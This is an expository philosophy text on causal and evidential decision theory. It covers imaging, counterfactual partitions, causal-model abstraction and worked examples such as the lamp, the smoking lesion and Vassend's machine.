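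The mathematics doesn't require the points to be complete worlds. We can image over the agent's three cells, which moves the whole 0.5 to "pressed, lit" or the whole 0.5 to "pressed, dark". But this has an odd consequence for an agent who knows that she hasn't pressed the button and that the lamp is dark. All her credence is then in one cell, so she counts as opinionated and has to be certain either that the lamp would have lit if she had pressed it or that it wouldn't have. Imaging over worlds gives her a credence of 0.7 that it would have lit, which is surely more sensible for someone who has never tested the circuit.

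Conditioning on an act, as Jeffrey's formula does, differs from imaging on it. *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions* (Elstein and Williams 2014) links this difference to the one between indicative and counterfactual conditionals. In the lamp example, the agent's conditional credence in light given that she presses is 0.35/0.5 = 0.7, the same as after imaging. If she then learns only that the lamp is dark, her conditional credence in light falls to 0, because if she did press, the circuit is broken. But her credence that the lamp would be lit if she had pressed is 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54, since it may be dark only because she didn't press the button.

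According to Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, the key feature of imaging is that if an agent is certain that a set of states is causally independent of her acts, imaging on an act doesn't change the probabilities of those states. The circuit's state is independent in this way, so the probability that it is intact stays at 0.7 after imaging on a press. An agent who doesn't distinguish intact from broken circuits can't apply this rule.

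### Dividing a cell's probability

The cell-by-cell calculation went wrong by moving all of the mixed cell's probability to one place. A weighted form of imaging allows us to divide it. Fusco traces the classic account of imaging from Stalnaker's semantics through Lewis's 1976 paper to Peter Gärdenfors in 1982. In the version that Sobel and Joyce use, as Gallow describes it, each world w and act A determine a whole probability distribution w^A over the A-worlds, and the probability of S after imaging is:

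P_A(S) = Σ_w P(w) · w^A(S)

Lewis's method is the special case where w^A always gives a single world probability 1.

Let f be the share of the mixed cell's probability that goes to "pressed, lit". If the agent's cells are again treated as the points, the probability of light if she presses is 0.35 + 0.5f. This is 0.35 when f is 0 and 0.85 when f is 1. When f is 0.7, it is 0.7, the same probability as when the worlds are the points.

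Joyce's general constraint on weighted imaging does not settle the division. According to Elstein and Williams, P_A(S) must be at least the agent's credence in A □→ S and at most one minus her credence in A □→ not-S. (Their note omits "one minus", though Gallow includes it in the corresponding constraint for chances.) Suppose the two pressed cells tie for nearest to "not pressed, dark". Under the truth condition in Lewis's *Ordering Semantics*, neither "it would light" nor "it would stay dark" is then true in the mixed cell, as with the coin that nobody tosses. Her credences in the two counterfactuals are 0.35 and 0.15, so the permitted range is 0.35 to 0.85, and every possible value of f satisfies the constraint.

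Gallow suggests a way of choosing weights that stays within Joyce's limits. Leaving chances aside, the agent finds everything that would be true if she did A, then spreads the probability over the worlds this leaves open in proportion to her prior credence in them. This works well at first when applied to her cells. From "not pressed, dark", both pressed cells are open and her credences in them are 0.35 and 0.15, so she divides the mixed cell's probability between them 70 to 30 without thinking about the circuit.

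This success depends on pressing being independent of the circuit. Suppose instead that the agent tends to press when the circuit is intact, perhaps because a faint hum from the wiring attracts her without her noticing it. Let the four worlds in the table have probabilities 0.45, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.25. The circuit is still intact with probability 0.7, and she still presses half the time. Calculated world by world, the probability that the lamp would light if she pressed is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.7, as before. But her credences in the pressed cells are now in the ratio 90 to 10. If she divides the mixed cell in that ratio, she gets 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9, which is her conditional credence in light given that she presses. The right division is 50 to 50, because half of the mixed cell's probability belongs to worlds with an intact circuit. This error doesn't count against Gallow's rule, which was meant for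 worlds. Applied to the worlds in this example, the rule gives 0.7, because it leaves only one pressed world open from each.

Some philosophers would prefer to do without nearness. Hajek (2025) argues that similarity makes some implausibly specific counterfactuals true and handles unspecific antecedents badly, and proposes using conditional chances instead. Elstein and Williams also favor chances, and hold that the agent's probability for S on the supposition of A should be her expectation of the chance of S given A. Just before she decides, the chance of light given a press is 1 if the circuit is intact and 0 if it is broken, so the expected chance is again 0.7. The mixed cell is just as much of a problem for this proposal, because the chance of light given a press differs between worlds in that cell.

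### When the two readings agree

A simple condition guarantees that the agent can treat her cells as if they were worlds:

*All the worlds in a cell have their nearest A-worlds in one and the same cell.*

Assume that she can tell whether she does A, so that A is a union of her cells, and that every world w has a single nearest A-world, w_A. For each cell E, let E* be the cell that contains the nearest A-worlds of all the worlds in E. On the cell-by-cell reading, E* is the nearest A-cell to E. Let S be any union of her cells and w any world in E. On the world-by-world reading, A □→ S is true at w if and only if w_A is in S. Since w_A is in E*, and S contains either all of E* or none of it, w_A is in S if and only if E* lies inside S. This is also the condition for A □→ S to be true in E on the cell-by-cell reading. The two readings therefore make the counterfactual true in exactly the same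 cells and give it the same probability, whatever the agent's credences are.

Cells where the agent does A always meet the condition, because each world there is its own nearest A-world. In the lamp example, this leaves only "not pressed, dark" to check. That cell fails the condition, because the nearest pressed worlds are in "pressed, lit" when the circuit is intact and in "pressed, dark" when it is broken.

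The condition is also necessary for every counterfactual of this form to be a union of her cells. If two worlds in one cell had nearest A-worlds in different cells S and T, then A □→ S would be true at one of them and false at the other. When the condition fails, the two readings can still give the same probability by coincidence, for instance when errors in two mixed cells cancel.

A finer partition can fail the condition even when a coarser one meets it. The partition into "pressed" and "not pressed" leaves out whether the lamp is lit, but it meets the condition because the probability can go to only one pressed cell. If the agent also distinguishes lit from dark, the condition fails. It holds again if she divides "not pressed, dark" by the state of the circuit. But that division builds into her states the counterfactual she was trying to evaluate, since an intact circuit is one where the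 lamp would light if she pressed.

A slightly mixed cell causes only a small error. Suppose we assign a nearest cell to each cell where the agent doesn't do A. Let ε be the largest share of any such cell's probability that belongs to worlds whose nearest A-worlds lie outside the assigned cell. The cell-by-cell probability of A □→ S is then wrong by at most ε times the probability that she doesn't do A. With "pressed, lit" as the nearest cell, ε is 0.3 and the limit is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which is the gap between 0.85 and 0.7. If the circuit were intact with probability 0.99, the error would be 0.005. An agent who has pressed thousands of reliable buttons can therefore ignore the wiring for most purposes.

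### Coarse and detailed causal models

Researchers who work on causal models have studied a similar problem for about a decade. They ask when a coarse model of a system preserves what a detailed one implies about interventions. A structural equation model has variables and an equation for each one, except the "exogenous" variables, whose values come from outside the model. A context is a setting of all the exogenous variables. To intervene on a variable, we replace its equation with a fixed value and leave the other equations unchanged.

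A detailed model of the lamp has variables for the button, the circuit and the light, and the light is on if the button is pressed and the circuit is intact. Setting the button to "pressed" leaves the circuit as it is, so the light comes on with probability 0.7, as on the world-by-world reading. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) connects interventions to nearest worlds by defining structures of nearer and farther states that correspond to a causal model. In the closest states where all the variables but one are fixed at given values, the remaining variable has the value that its equation gives. Stern reports a result by Rachel Briggs that interventions and nearest worlds give different results when the consequent is itself a counterfactual, but the counterfactuals in the expected-utility formula are usually simpler.

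Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, call a coarse model an exact transformation of a detailed one if intervening in the detailed model and then coarsening the result always gives the same probabilities as making the corresponding intervention directly in the coarse model. Every coarse intervention must correspond to at least one detailed intervention, and if one detailed intervention extends another, the corresponding coarse ones must be related in the same way.

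Their example of a failure is total cholesterol. Two diets can raise it equally, one through a type of cholesterol that promotes heart disease and the other through a type that protects against it, so no single effect of total cholesterol on heart disease fits both diets. (The problem here comes from a coarse description of the intervention, not of the states.) By contrast, an average of many variables can work if they affect a second group of variables linearly and each has the same total effect on that group. Different settings with the same average then produce the same average in the second group.

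One of their theorems applies to the lamp. In a model without causal loops, we can drop any variable that nobody intervenes on and still have an exact transformation. If nobody intervenes on the circuit, we can use a model with only the button and the light, which gives a probability of 0.7 that the lamp lights when the agent presses the button.

This is compatible with the failure of the agreement condition. The model mentions only the things that the agent distinguishes, but its equation for the light now contains a noise term that represents the state of the circuit, taking one value with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. If the agent tends to press when the circuit is intact, the noise terms for the button and the light must also be correlated. Rubenstein and colleagues allow such correlations and point out that the theorem would fail without them. The coarse model therefore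 has fewer explicit variables, but it still distinguishes two cases within the cell "not pressed, dark".

Rubenstein and colleagues compare probabilities and say they do not discuss counterfactual reasoning. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that matching probabilities can hide large differences between models. They describe two unrelated models that are exact transformations of each other because, in each, a single context has all the probability and the only permitted intervention is to do nothing. They therefore require a match to be possible for every probability distribution over the detailed contexts. They prove that this requirement is equivalent to one that doesn't involve probabilities. There must be a map from detailed contexts to coarse ones such that, in every context and for every permitted intervention, coarsening the detailed model's result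 gives the coarse model's result in the corresponding context.

The coarse lamp model passes this test if its contexts include the noise term. If its only contexts are the agent's own cells, the two detailed contexts where she doesn't press must map to the same coarse context. Pressing would light the lamp in one of them and leave it dark in the other, but the coarse model can give only one result, so no suitable map exists. With the agent's cells as contexts, Beckers and Halpern's condition becomes the agreement condition, applied to each permitted act.

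Beckers and Halpern's stricter notions of abstraction also take account of interventions that the coarse model cannot describe. For example, cutting a wire in the circuit corresponds to doing nothing in a model that contains only the button and the light, yet it changes whether a press lights the lamp. The coarse model is therefore an abstraction as long as nobody intervenes on the circuit, but not a "strong" abstraction. Beckers and Halpern give the example of a falling object described by its kinetic and potential energy. An intervention on its mass changes both energies but has no counterpart at that level. The weaker notion is enough for the agent in front of the lamp, because her only options are to press the button or not.

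Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, derive many of the existing definitions from one equation: coarsening the input and then asking the coarse question gives the same result as asking the detailed question and then coarsening the answer. The agreement condition has the same form. Going from a world to its cell and then to the nearest A-cell must lead to the same cell as going to the nearest A-world and then to that world's cell. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) requires agreement in every setting of the exogenous variables and defines a measure of how badly a coarse model falls short for a given intervention. Such a measure is more useful than a pass-or-fail test for models that are only roughly right.

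Some methods work with groups of outcomes without requiring this kind of agreement. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes one for AI systems that act by producing text. It groups possible actions under headings such as "cautious" and "courageous" and infers which group the system's action would have fallen into. There should be enough groups to preserve important differences, but few enough to interpret easily. This is a reasonable aim for explaining behavior, but a grouping that is easy to interpret can still mix cases that an act would affect differently, as "not pressed, dark" does.

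Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, considers coarse descriptions of deterministic systems. In one of his examples, X is a number from 1 to 100, all equally likely, and Y always equals X. If we record only whether X is at most 40, that record no longer determines Y. When X is in the lower group, each of the 40 possible values of Y has a probability of 1/40. One might recover coarse counterfactuals from the detailed model by using what Beckers calls inversion distributions, which give the probability of each detailed state given the coarse value. The 70 to 30 division is the inversion distribution for "not pressed, dark", with 0.7 for an intact circuit and 0.3 for a broken one.

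Beckers doesn't develop this proposal, partly because many concepts, such as "civil war", "inflation" and "being grateful", have no settled relation to a more detailed description. No one has decided exactly which detailed courses of events count as a civil war, and learning more of the details wouldn't settle it. When a government wonders whether there would be a civil war if it banned a party, the nearest world where it does so may be neither clearly inside the cell "civil war" nor clearly outside it. The world-by-world reading requires every world to belong to exactly one of the agent's cells. The cell-by-cell reading doesn't require this, but it still needs an account of which cell is nearest.

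## How does the partition separate evidential from causal decision theory?

Some causal decision theorists avoid asking which world or cell is nearest. They put what they believe about causes into the partition itself, and inside each cell they use ordinary conditional probability. Adam Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* gives the rule that these theories share. Let K range over the cells of a partition. The probability of X on the supposition that the agent does A is then:

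P_A(X) = Σ_K P(K) · P(X | A & K)

The agent finds the probability of a proposition X given the act and each cell, then averages these probabilities, weighting each by her unconditional credence in the cell. She evaluates the act by averaging the values of the possible worlds, weighted by the resulting probabilities. The result equals Σ_K P(K) · U(A & K), where U(A & K) is calculated by Jeffrey's formula.

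The coarsest partition has a single cell that contains every world. That cell has probability 1, so the rule reduces to P_A(X) = P(X | A), the probability that Jeffrey's formula uses. Applying the rule with this partition therefore gives EDT.

Adding cells doesn't by itself make a theory causal. For any partition, we can write Jeffrey's probability as:

P(X | A) = Σ_K P(K | A) · P(X | A & K)

This differs from the rule above only in the weight on each cell, which is P(K | A) instead of P(K). The rule above can depart from EDT only if the act is evidence about which cell the agent is in, since otherwise the two weights are equal. With the cells "rain in Paris" and "no rain in Paris", for example, the rule still gives the evidential probabilities.

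### The smoking lesion

Philosophers often illustrate the difference with a case where smoking and cancer have a common cause. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend 2022) uses a gene as the cause. This example uses a lesion and made-up numbers. Half of all people have the lesion. 80 per cent of people with the lesion smoke, compared with 20 per cent of people without it. The probability of cancer is 0.9 with the lesion and 0.1 without it, whether or not a person smokes. Smoking adds 10 to the agent's utility, and cancer subtracts 100.

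With a single cell, the agent asks how probable cancer is given each act. Since 80 per cent of smokers have the lesion, P(cancer | smoke) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Only 20 per cent of non-smokers have it, so P(cancer | abstain) = 0.26. Hence:

U(smoke) = 10 − 0.74 × 100 = −64

U(abstain) = −0.26 × 100 = −26

Abstaining looks much better. Now let the cells be "lesion" and "no lesion". The utilities are:

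| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −80 | 0 |
| Abstain | −90 | −10 |

Each cell has probability 0.5, so:

U(smoke) = 0.5 × (−80) + 0.5 × 0 = −40

U(abstain) = 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−10) = −50

The ranking has reversed. Smoking is better by 10 in each column, so it ranks higher whatever the agent's credence in the lesion. An evidential theorist can use the same table, but she weights the lesion column by 0.8 for smoking and 0.2 for abstaining, which gives −64 and −26 again.

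An agent who doesn't know about the lesion can't use this partition. She might instead know of a blood marker found in 80 per cent of people with the lesion and 20 per cent of people without it, whether or not they smoke. With "marker" and "no marker" as cells, the rule gives about −57.6 for smoking and −32.4 for abstaining. The marker corrects only a small part of the error, so abstaining still scores higher. The marker would have to match the lesion in slightly more than 96 per cent of people before smoking scored higher. At 97 per cent, the scores are −44.1 for smoking and −45.9 for abstaining. A causal decision theorist with a poor partition can therefore reach the same recommendation as evidential decision theory.

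Evidential theorists can sometimes reach the causal recommendation without distinguishing more cells. Vassend describes Ellery Eells's "tickle defense", in which the agent notices an urge for a cigarette and takes it into account before choosing. Suppose the lesion affects smoking only through this urge. The urge occurs in 90 per cent of people with the lesion and 10 per cent of those without it, and 87.5 per cent of people who feel it smoke, compared with 12.5 per cent of people who don't. These figures yield the same smoking rates as before. An agent who feels the urge already has a credence of 0.9 in the lesion, and deciding to smoke gives her no further evidence of it. Her credence in cancer is 0.82 whatever she does, so Jeffrey's formula gives −72 for smoking and −82 for abstaining. The defense depends on self-knowledge, because smoking is still some evidence of cancer if the lesion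 also influences her choice in a way she can't detect.

### Cells that the act influences

The opposite error occurs when the partition includes something that the act does influence. The student from earlier, for whom a pass is worth 8 and the party 2, has a credence in passing of 0.9 if she studies and 0.3 if she goes out. If these figures reflect only the effects of studying, a single cell correctly favors studying. Now let the cells be "pass" and "fail". The probability of passing given that she studies and passes is 1, and given that she studies and fails it is 0. The rule therefore gives:

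P_study(pass) = P(pass) × 1 + P(fail) × 0 = P(pass)

The same calculation applies to the party, so the comparison no longer reflects the influence of studying, and the party comes out ahead by 2, as it did with Savage's formula.

By the same calculation, supposing an act doesn't change the probability of any proposition that is a union of cells. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* calls this property suppositional independence. So when we put a proposition into the partition, we treat it as something the agent can't influence, which is correct for the lesion but wrong for the exam result.

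The rule gives no value for a cell K that is incompatible with the act A, because no world belongs to both and calculating P(X | A & K) would mean dividing zero by zero. This happens in the earlier version of the exam example where diligent students always study and idle students always go out. A diligent student would have passed with probability 0.8 after the party, but the agent can't get that figure by dividing her credences, because she gives no credence to a diligent student going out. She could instead treat conditional probabilities as basic, as Vassend does, following Alan Hájek. This helps if the act and the cell are compatible but have a joint probability of zero, though not if they contradict each other.

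A causal theorist can't avoid choosing cells by using the finest partition. If every world is its own cell, each cell already settles what the agent does. An act A then contradicts every cell where she does something else, and the terms for those cells are undefined. If we leave out those terms and rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1, we get P(X | A), because the remaining weights belong to the worlds where she does A. The finest partition then leads to EDT, just as the coarsest one does.

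### Skyrms's factors and Lewis's hypotheses

Brian Skyrms's rule for choosing K separates what the agent may influence from what she may not. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, each Kᵢ is a possible full specification of the factors outside her influence, and each Cⱼ describes factors that she may influence. Skyrms ranks acts by their K-expectation:

EU_K(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) Σⱼ P(Cⱼ | Kᵢ & A) · U(Cⱼ & Kᵢ & A)

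For the smoker, the K's are "lesion" and "no lesion", and the C's are "cancer" and "no cancer". If she has the lesion and smokes, the inner sum is 0.9 × (−90) + 0.1 × 10 = −80, the first entry in the table above. For the student, passing and failing are among the C's, so the formula counts the effect of studying.

The word "full" in Skyrms's rule matters because a partition can consist entirely of things outside the agent's influence and still mislead her. Suppose that last night an employee slept well or badly, and her employer decided whether to give her a bonus. Sleeping well and getting the bonus are independent, and each has probability ½. She goes running this evening with probability 0.9 if she slept well and 0.1 if she slept badly. A friend who knows both facts has put a note in her bag if she slept well, is getting the bonus, or both. She hasn't looked in the bag.

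Running affects neither the bonus nor the note. With a single cell, her credence in the bonus is 0.5 whether or not she runs, which is correct. With "note" and "no note" as cells, the rule gives:

P_run(bonus) = 0.75 × 0.5/0.95 + 0.25 × 0 ≈ 0.39

P_stay(bonus) = 0.75 × 0.5/0.55 + 0.25 × 0 ≈ 0.68

She would conclude that running substantially lowers her chance of a bonus, even though her employer has already decided whether to give her one. She makes this mistake because, if there is a note, running suggests that she slept well, which is enough to explain the note without a bonus. If we add her sleep to the partition, the probability of a bonus returns to 0.5 for both acts. Adding one distinction to a partition can therefore move an agent further from the right answer, even if adding another corrects the mistake.

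Lewis's dependency hypotheses describe how things depend on the agent's acts, not the factors that make them depend that way. If, for each act, there is a fact about whether the student would pass, she has four hypotheses to consider. The credences below are one set that fits the example of the diligent and idle students, where the counterfactual formula gave 6 for studying and 6.4 for the party.

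| Dependency hypothesis | Credence | Study | Party |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would pass either way | 0.45 | 8 | 10 |
| She would pass only if she studied | 0.30 | 8 | 2 |
| She would pass only if she went out | 0.10 | 0 | 10 |
| She would fail either way | 0.15 | 0 | 2 |

Weighting each row by its credence gives 6 and 6.4 again. Each hypothesis is a conjunction of counterfactuals, one for each act. Her credence that she would pass if she studied is the sum of her credences in the rows where she would, 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75. The counterfactual formula adds these credences before multiplying by the utilities, while Lewis's formula multiplies first and then adds. According to Gallow, the equivalence assumes that it is determinate which outcome each act would have, that each outcome settles everything the agent cares about, and that outcomes are combinations of acts and states.

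Lewis didn't think that outcomes are always determinate, so his considered hypotheses are about chances. One might be that the student's chance of passing would be 0.9 if she studied and 0.8 if she went out, and another that these chances would be 0.6 and 0.3. The smoker's two hypotheses are that, whatever she did, her chance of cancer would be 0.9 or that it would be 0.1. These correspond to Skyrms's "lesion" and "no lesion".

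Lewis and Skyrms differ over counterfactuals. According to Gallow, Skyrms wanted to avoid unanalyzed counterfactuals because ordinary subjunctive conditionals are ambiguous, and defined K by "the factors outside our influence at the time of decision". Skyrms then analyzed the probability of a counterfactual as an expected chance, given the act and those factors. Lewis thought the disagreements among causal theorists about the nature of dependency hypotheses were small. Brad Armendt agrees that the versions are very similar in spirit, but thinks their differences are philosophically significant.

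The difference often doesn't matter for calculating expected utility. Gallow proves that two partitions give the same values when one refines the other, if both meet two conditions. Each cell together with an act must fix the chances, and the agent's credences given the act and the cell must match those chances. Dividing "lesion" according to whether it rained yesterday doesn't change the values, because the chance of cancer is 0.9 in both parts. Dividing it according to whether the agent will get cancer breaks the second condition, because her credence in cancer given one of the new cells is 1. The note fails the first condition, because "note" together with running leaves open whether her employer has granted the bonus, and so doesn't fix the chance that she gets it.

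### Is Lewis's partition the agent's own?

A dependency hypothesis is maximally specific, but only about how the things the agent cares about depend on her acts, so her interests limit how fine the partition has to be. A student who cares only about passing and the party needs the four hypotheses in the table. If she cared about her mark out of 100, there would be 101 possible results for each act and 101², or 10,201, hypotheses. A third option, such as going to bed early, would raise the number above a million.

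Gallow contrasts Lewis's partition with one suggested by Brian Hedden, in which each cell describes everything that would be true whatever the agent chose. In Hedden's partition, the result of a lottery already drawn in another country would distinguish two cells even if nobody involved in the student's decision had bought a ticket. Lewis's partition doesn't separate cells by the lottery result unless it bears on something the student cares about.

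Lewis's partition also demands less understanding from the agent than Skyrms's does. The smoker can assign a credence to the hypothesis that her chance of cancer is high whatever she does, even if she has no concept of a lesion. A student who has never heard that examiners rescale marks can wonder whether she would pass if she studied. The hypothesis that she would pass covers cases where rescaling would save her, although her credence in it might change if she learned of the practice. To use Skyrms's partition as stated, both would have to specify these factors.

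But an agent rarely distinguishes all of Lewis's cells. If the hypotheses specify chances instead of definite results, the student's chance of passing could be any number from 0 to 1 on each act, and each pair of numbers is a different hypothesis. She may never have considered whether the chances are 0.82 and 0.61 or 0.83 and 0.60. The agent's concerns determine which facts Lewis's partition is about, but it has a separate cell for every way those facts could be, whether or not she has a credence in each.

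There may not even be facts that fine-grained. Gallow quotes Joyce's example of the chance that a child you never had would have grown up to be a dentist. Joyce thinks this chance has no determinate value, because nothing in the actual world makes one number right. Lewis assumed that such chances were determinate, but had misgivings about the assumption. A parent deciding whether to have another child could still compare rough hypotheses, such as that the child would probably be happy. These hypotheses are cells of a partition she might have, but they are not maximally specific.

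The student can often replace the fine hypotheses with a few coarse ones. She can safely put several into one cell if each act has nearly the same value under all of them. For example, she can merge the hypothesis that her chances are 0.82 and 0.61 with the hypothesis that they are 0.83 and 0.60. A constant difference between the acts is not enough, because smoking is better by 10 both with the lesion and without it, yet merging those two cells reverses the ranking. Merging all her hypotheses would return her to EDT.

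### Adjusting for common causes

Researchers who work with causal models have a practical method for choosing such cells. They draw a graph with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. In the smoking case, one arrow runs from the lesion to smoking and another from the lesion to cancer. Vassend uses a version of CDT in which acting is an intervention, which removes the arrows into the act and leaves the rest of the graph alone. Once the arrow from the lesion to smoking is gone, the lesion keeps its original probability, and the probability of cancer given an intervention to smoke, written do(smoke), is:

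P(cancer | do(smoke)) = Σ_L P(L) · P(cancer | smoke & L)

Here L ranges over "lesion" and "no lesion". This is the supposition rule with the lesion as K, and it gives a probability of 0.5, as before.

Under Judea Pearl's back-door criterion, a set of variables is suitable for this calculation if none of them is an effect of the act and together they block every path between the act and the outcome that begins with an arrow into the act. Holding a common cause fixed blocks the path that runs through it. If two arrows on a path point into the same variable, the path is already blocked, and holding that variable fixed opens it.

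The criterion explains both earlier mistakes. The exam result is an effect of studying, so the student mustn't adjust for it. In the note example, a path leads from running back to good sleep, forward to the note, and back to the bonus. The arrows from sleep and the bonus meet at the note, so the path is harmless until the employee adjusts for the note.

A partition that meets the criterion can be much coarser than Lewis's. Suppose asbestos exposure also affects cancer, so that people with the lesion have a 0.95 chance of cancer if they were exposed and 0.85 if they weren't. Half of them were exposed, and exposure is unrelated to smoking. The cell "lesion" no longer fixes the chance of cancer, so it isn't one of Lewis's dependency hypotheses. But P(cancer | smoke & lesion) is still 0.9, because the conditional probability averages correctly over exposure, and the smoker can make the right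 choice without knowing about asbestos. Ignoring a factor is less safe if it also influences whether she smokes.

This makes the criterion helpful to an agent with a coarse partition, but she needs to know enough about the causal structure to apply it. She can't tell from the figures alone whether smoking causes cancer or a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. If she believes that smoking is the cause and knows of no lesion, she has good reason to abstain under both theories, even though her belief is false.

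### Is conditioning on common causes enough?

Vassend argues that EDT can't reproduce everything that is right about causal reasoning, even if the evidential theorist can condition on the relevant common causes. In Vassend's example, which is unrelated to Newcomb's problem, your computer usually works well but sometimes freezes. You know nothing about repairing computers, and there is no repair shop nearby. You should leave the computer alone, because doing so won't change how it behaves, while meddling will probably make it worse. These two claims settle what you should do even if you have no precise probabilities, but Vassend contends that EDT can't represent both of them.

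The argument uses a simplified machine with a hidden setting and an adjustable part. The setting influences the part, and the machine works exactly when the two match. To add numbers to Vassend's description, suppose the setting is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and the part matches it 90 per cent of the time if nobody interferes. You can force the part to position 1, force it to position 2, or see a movie. Forcing the part breaks its connection with the setting, so the machine works with probability 0.5. If you see the movie, it works with probability 0.9.

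Vassend translates the two claims into EDT's terms. Going to the movie makes no difference if P(works | movie) = P(works), and forcing the part makes things worse if P(works | force) is less than P(works) for both positions. But P(works) is an average of the three conditional probabilities, weighted by the probabilities of the three acts, so if one of the three equals the average, the other two can't both be below it. With a probability of 0.8 for the movie and 0.1 for each way of forcing the part, P(works) is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. On EDT, deciding to go to the movie therefore raises your confidence that the machine works from 0.82 to 0.9. Conditioning on a common cause doesn't help, because nothing in the example is a plausible common cause of your choice and the machine's working.

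Interventionist CDT begins with a probability function for the machine on its own. Doing nothing leaves this function unchanged by definition, so the machine works with probability 0.9 both before and after you choose the movie. Forcing the part lowers that probability to 0.5.

Vassend's proof has a gap. It assumes only that some assignment of probabilities to your acts would fit your other credences, not that you have credences about those acts. If that assignment gives the movie a probability of 1, then P(works) is 0.9 and both claims hold. The proof derives the contradiction by multiplying a strict inequality by the probability of each way of interfering, but when those probabilities are zero, both sides become zero and the strict inequality no longer holds. We can fill the gap by requiring that you give interfering a nonzero probability. This seems reasonable for someone who hasn't decided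 yet, but it makes the argument depend on probabilities for acts after all.

Vassend accepts that EDT recommends the movie, since 0.9 is greater than 0.5, but objects to how we arrive at that recommendation. Vassend considers a computer that breaks down about once every three weeks, so 2/3 is a natural credence that it will survive the next week. An evidential theorist who thinks she might meddle can't simply adopt this observed frequency as her credence, which Vassend counts against EDT. But she observed that frequency in weeks when she left the computer alone, so she can use 2/3 as her credence that it will survive, conditional on her leaving it alone. If she has a 0.2 probability of meddling, and meddling would lower the computer's chance of surviving to 1/3, her overall credence should be 0.6, which is also the figure anyone taking bets on the computer would use.

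Vassend also argues that if evidential theorists may use any kind of causal reasoning to justify their conditional probabilities, they could set P(cancer | smoke) equal to P(cancer | do(smoke)), and their dispute with CDT would vanish. But in the original lesion case, where the agent has no urge to go by, she should be 74 per cent confident on learning that she smokes that she will get cancer. Setting the figure at 0.5 would misstate her beliefs, whatever she thinks about causes. For the machine, by contrast, her evidence supports conditional credences of 0.9 and 0.5, and she can compare them directly without asking whether either equals P(works).

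The argument also applies to causal theories other than the interventionist one. With the machine's hidden setting as K, the rule that Skyrms and Lewis share gives a probability of 0.9 that the machine will work if the agent goes to the movie and 0.5 if she forces the part, while her overall credence that it will work is still 0.82. So on their theories too, supposing that she goes to the movie raises the probability. The interventionist can deny this by using a second probability function that describes the machine apart from anything the agent might do, and neither Skyrms's partition nor Lewis's supplies one.

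## Can causal decision theory be made independent of the partition?

The rule that Skyrms and Lewis share is reliable only when the agent uses a suitable partition. Other causal theorists have looked for a formula that gives an act the same value whichever partition the agent uses.

The counterfactual formula is not independent of the partition if the states leave something relevant open, as rain in Paris did in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the smoker in the lesion example uses rain and no rain in Paris as her states. Neither state settles whether she has the lesion. If she fills this gap with ordinary conditional probabilities, the formula gives −64 for smoking and −26 for abstaining, so it recommends abstaining. With the states "lesion" and "no lesion", it gives −40 for smoking and −50 for abstaining, so it recommends smoking.

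The formula therefore treats the states causally and everything they leave open evidentially.

### Sobel's calculation over worlds

Sobel's solution is to begin with states that leave nothing open. His basic formula, in the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses whole worlds:

EU(A) = Σ_w P(A □→ w) · U(w)

A world already includes what the agent does, so only worlds where she does A carry any weight. But if it is a matter of chance whether the smoker would get cancer, there may be no fact about which world would result. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Letters from Long Ago*, gives a form of Sobel's theory that allows for chance. Let w^A(v) be the chance, according to world w, that v would be the actual world if she did A:

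EU(A) = Σ_w P(w) · Σ_v w^A(v) · U(v)

The inner sum is the utility of A at w, and it has a value even if the agent does something else at w. Smoking has a utility of −80 at every world where she has the lesion and 0 at every other world. She gives each kind of world a credence of 1/2, so smoking scores −40. Abstaining scores −50 by the same method.

Sobel then looked for calculations with coarser states that would match this one. He proved that, for any partition:

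EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ) · U(A given Sᵢ)

We can take U(A given S) to be the average of A's utilities at the worlds in S, weighted by the agent's credences in those worlds given S. For each world w in S, P(S) × P(w | S) equals P(w). Since each world lies in exactly one state, the terms add up to the sum over worlds, which proves the theorem.

The theorem holds even for states that the act influences. In the earlier lamp example, light is worth 10 and pressing subtracts 6. If the states are "lit" and "dark", the agent's credences in them are 0.35 and 0.65. If the lamp is lit, the circuit is intact, so U(press given lit) is 4. If the lamp is dark, her credence that the circuit is intact is 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54, so U(press given dark) is about −0.62. The weighted total is 0.35 × 4 + 0.65 × (−0.62), or about 1, the same as in the calculation over worlds. The utility of the conjunction "press and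 dark" is lower, at −6, because it includes only worlds where she presses and gets no light, while "press given dark" also covers a lamp that is dark only because nobody has pressed the button.

A companion theorem of Sobel's keeps the utilities of conjunctions but applies only to some partitions. He thought this restricted theorem was more useful in practice but less important for theory than the unrestricted one.

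Sobel's formula also depends on how we read its conditional. Schwarz notes that Sobel's definition seems to count only an act's causal consequences, and finds such a theory untenable. A whole world can hardly be a consequence of an act, since it includes a past that the act didn't cause. On a strictly causal reading, the weights on worlds might therefore add up to less than 1. The calculations above use the weaker reading, on which w is the world there would be if the act were performed.

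### Joyce's and Weirich's formulas

Joyce keeps coarse states and changes how the agent averages inside them. Let P_A be her credences after imaging on A, which moves the probability of each world without A to the nearest worlds with A. Joyce's formula is:

EU(A) = Σᵢ P_A(Sᵢ) · Σ_w P_A(w | Sᵢ) · U(w)

The inner sum replaces the ordinary utility of "A and Sᵢ". The proof of invariance is the same as for Jeffrey's formula, with P_A in place of P( · | A), because P_A(S) × P_A(w | S) equals P_A(w) for every w in S. Joyce writes the weight on each state as P(A □→ S), which equals P_A(S) if conditional excluded middle holds. Otherwise it can be smaller, and then only P_A(S) is sure to cancel the denominator of P_A(w | S).

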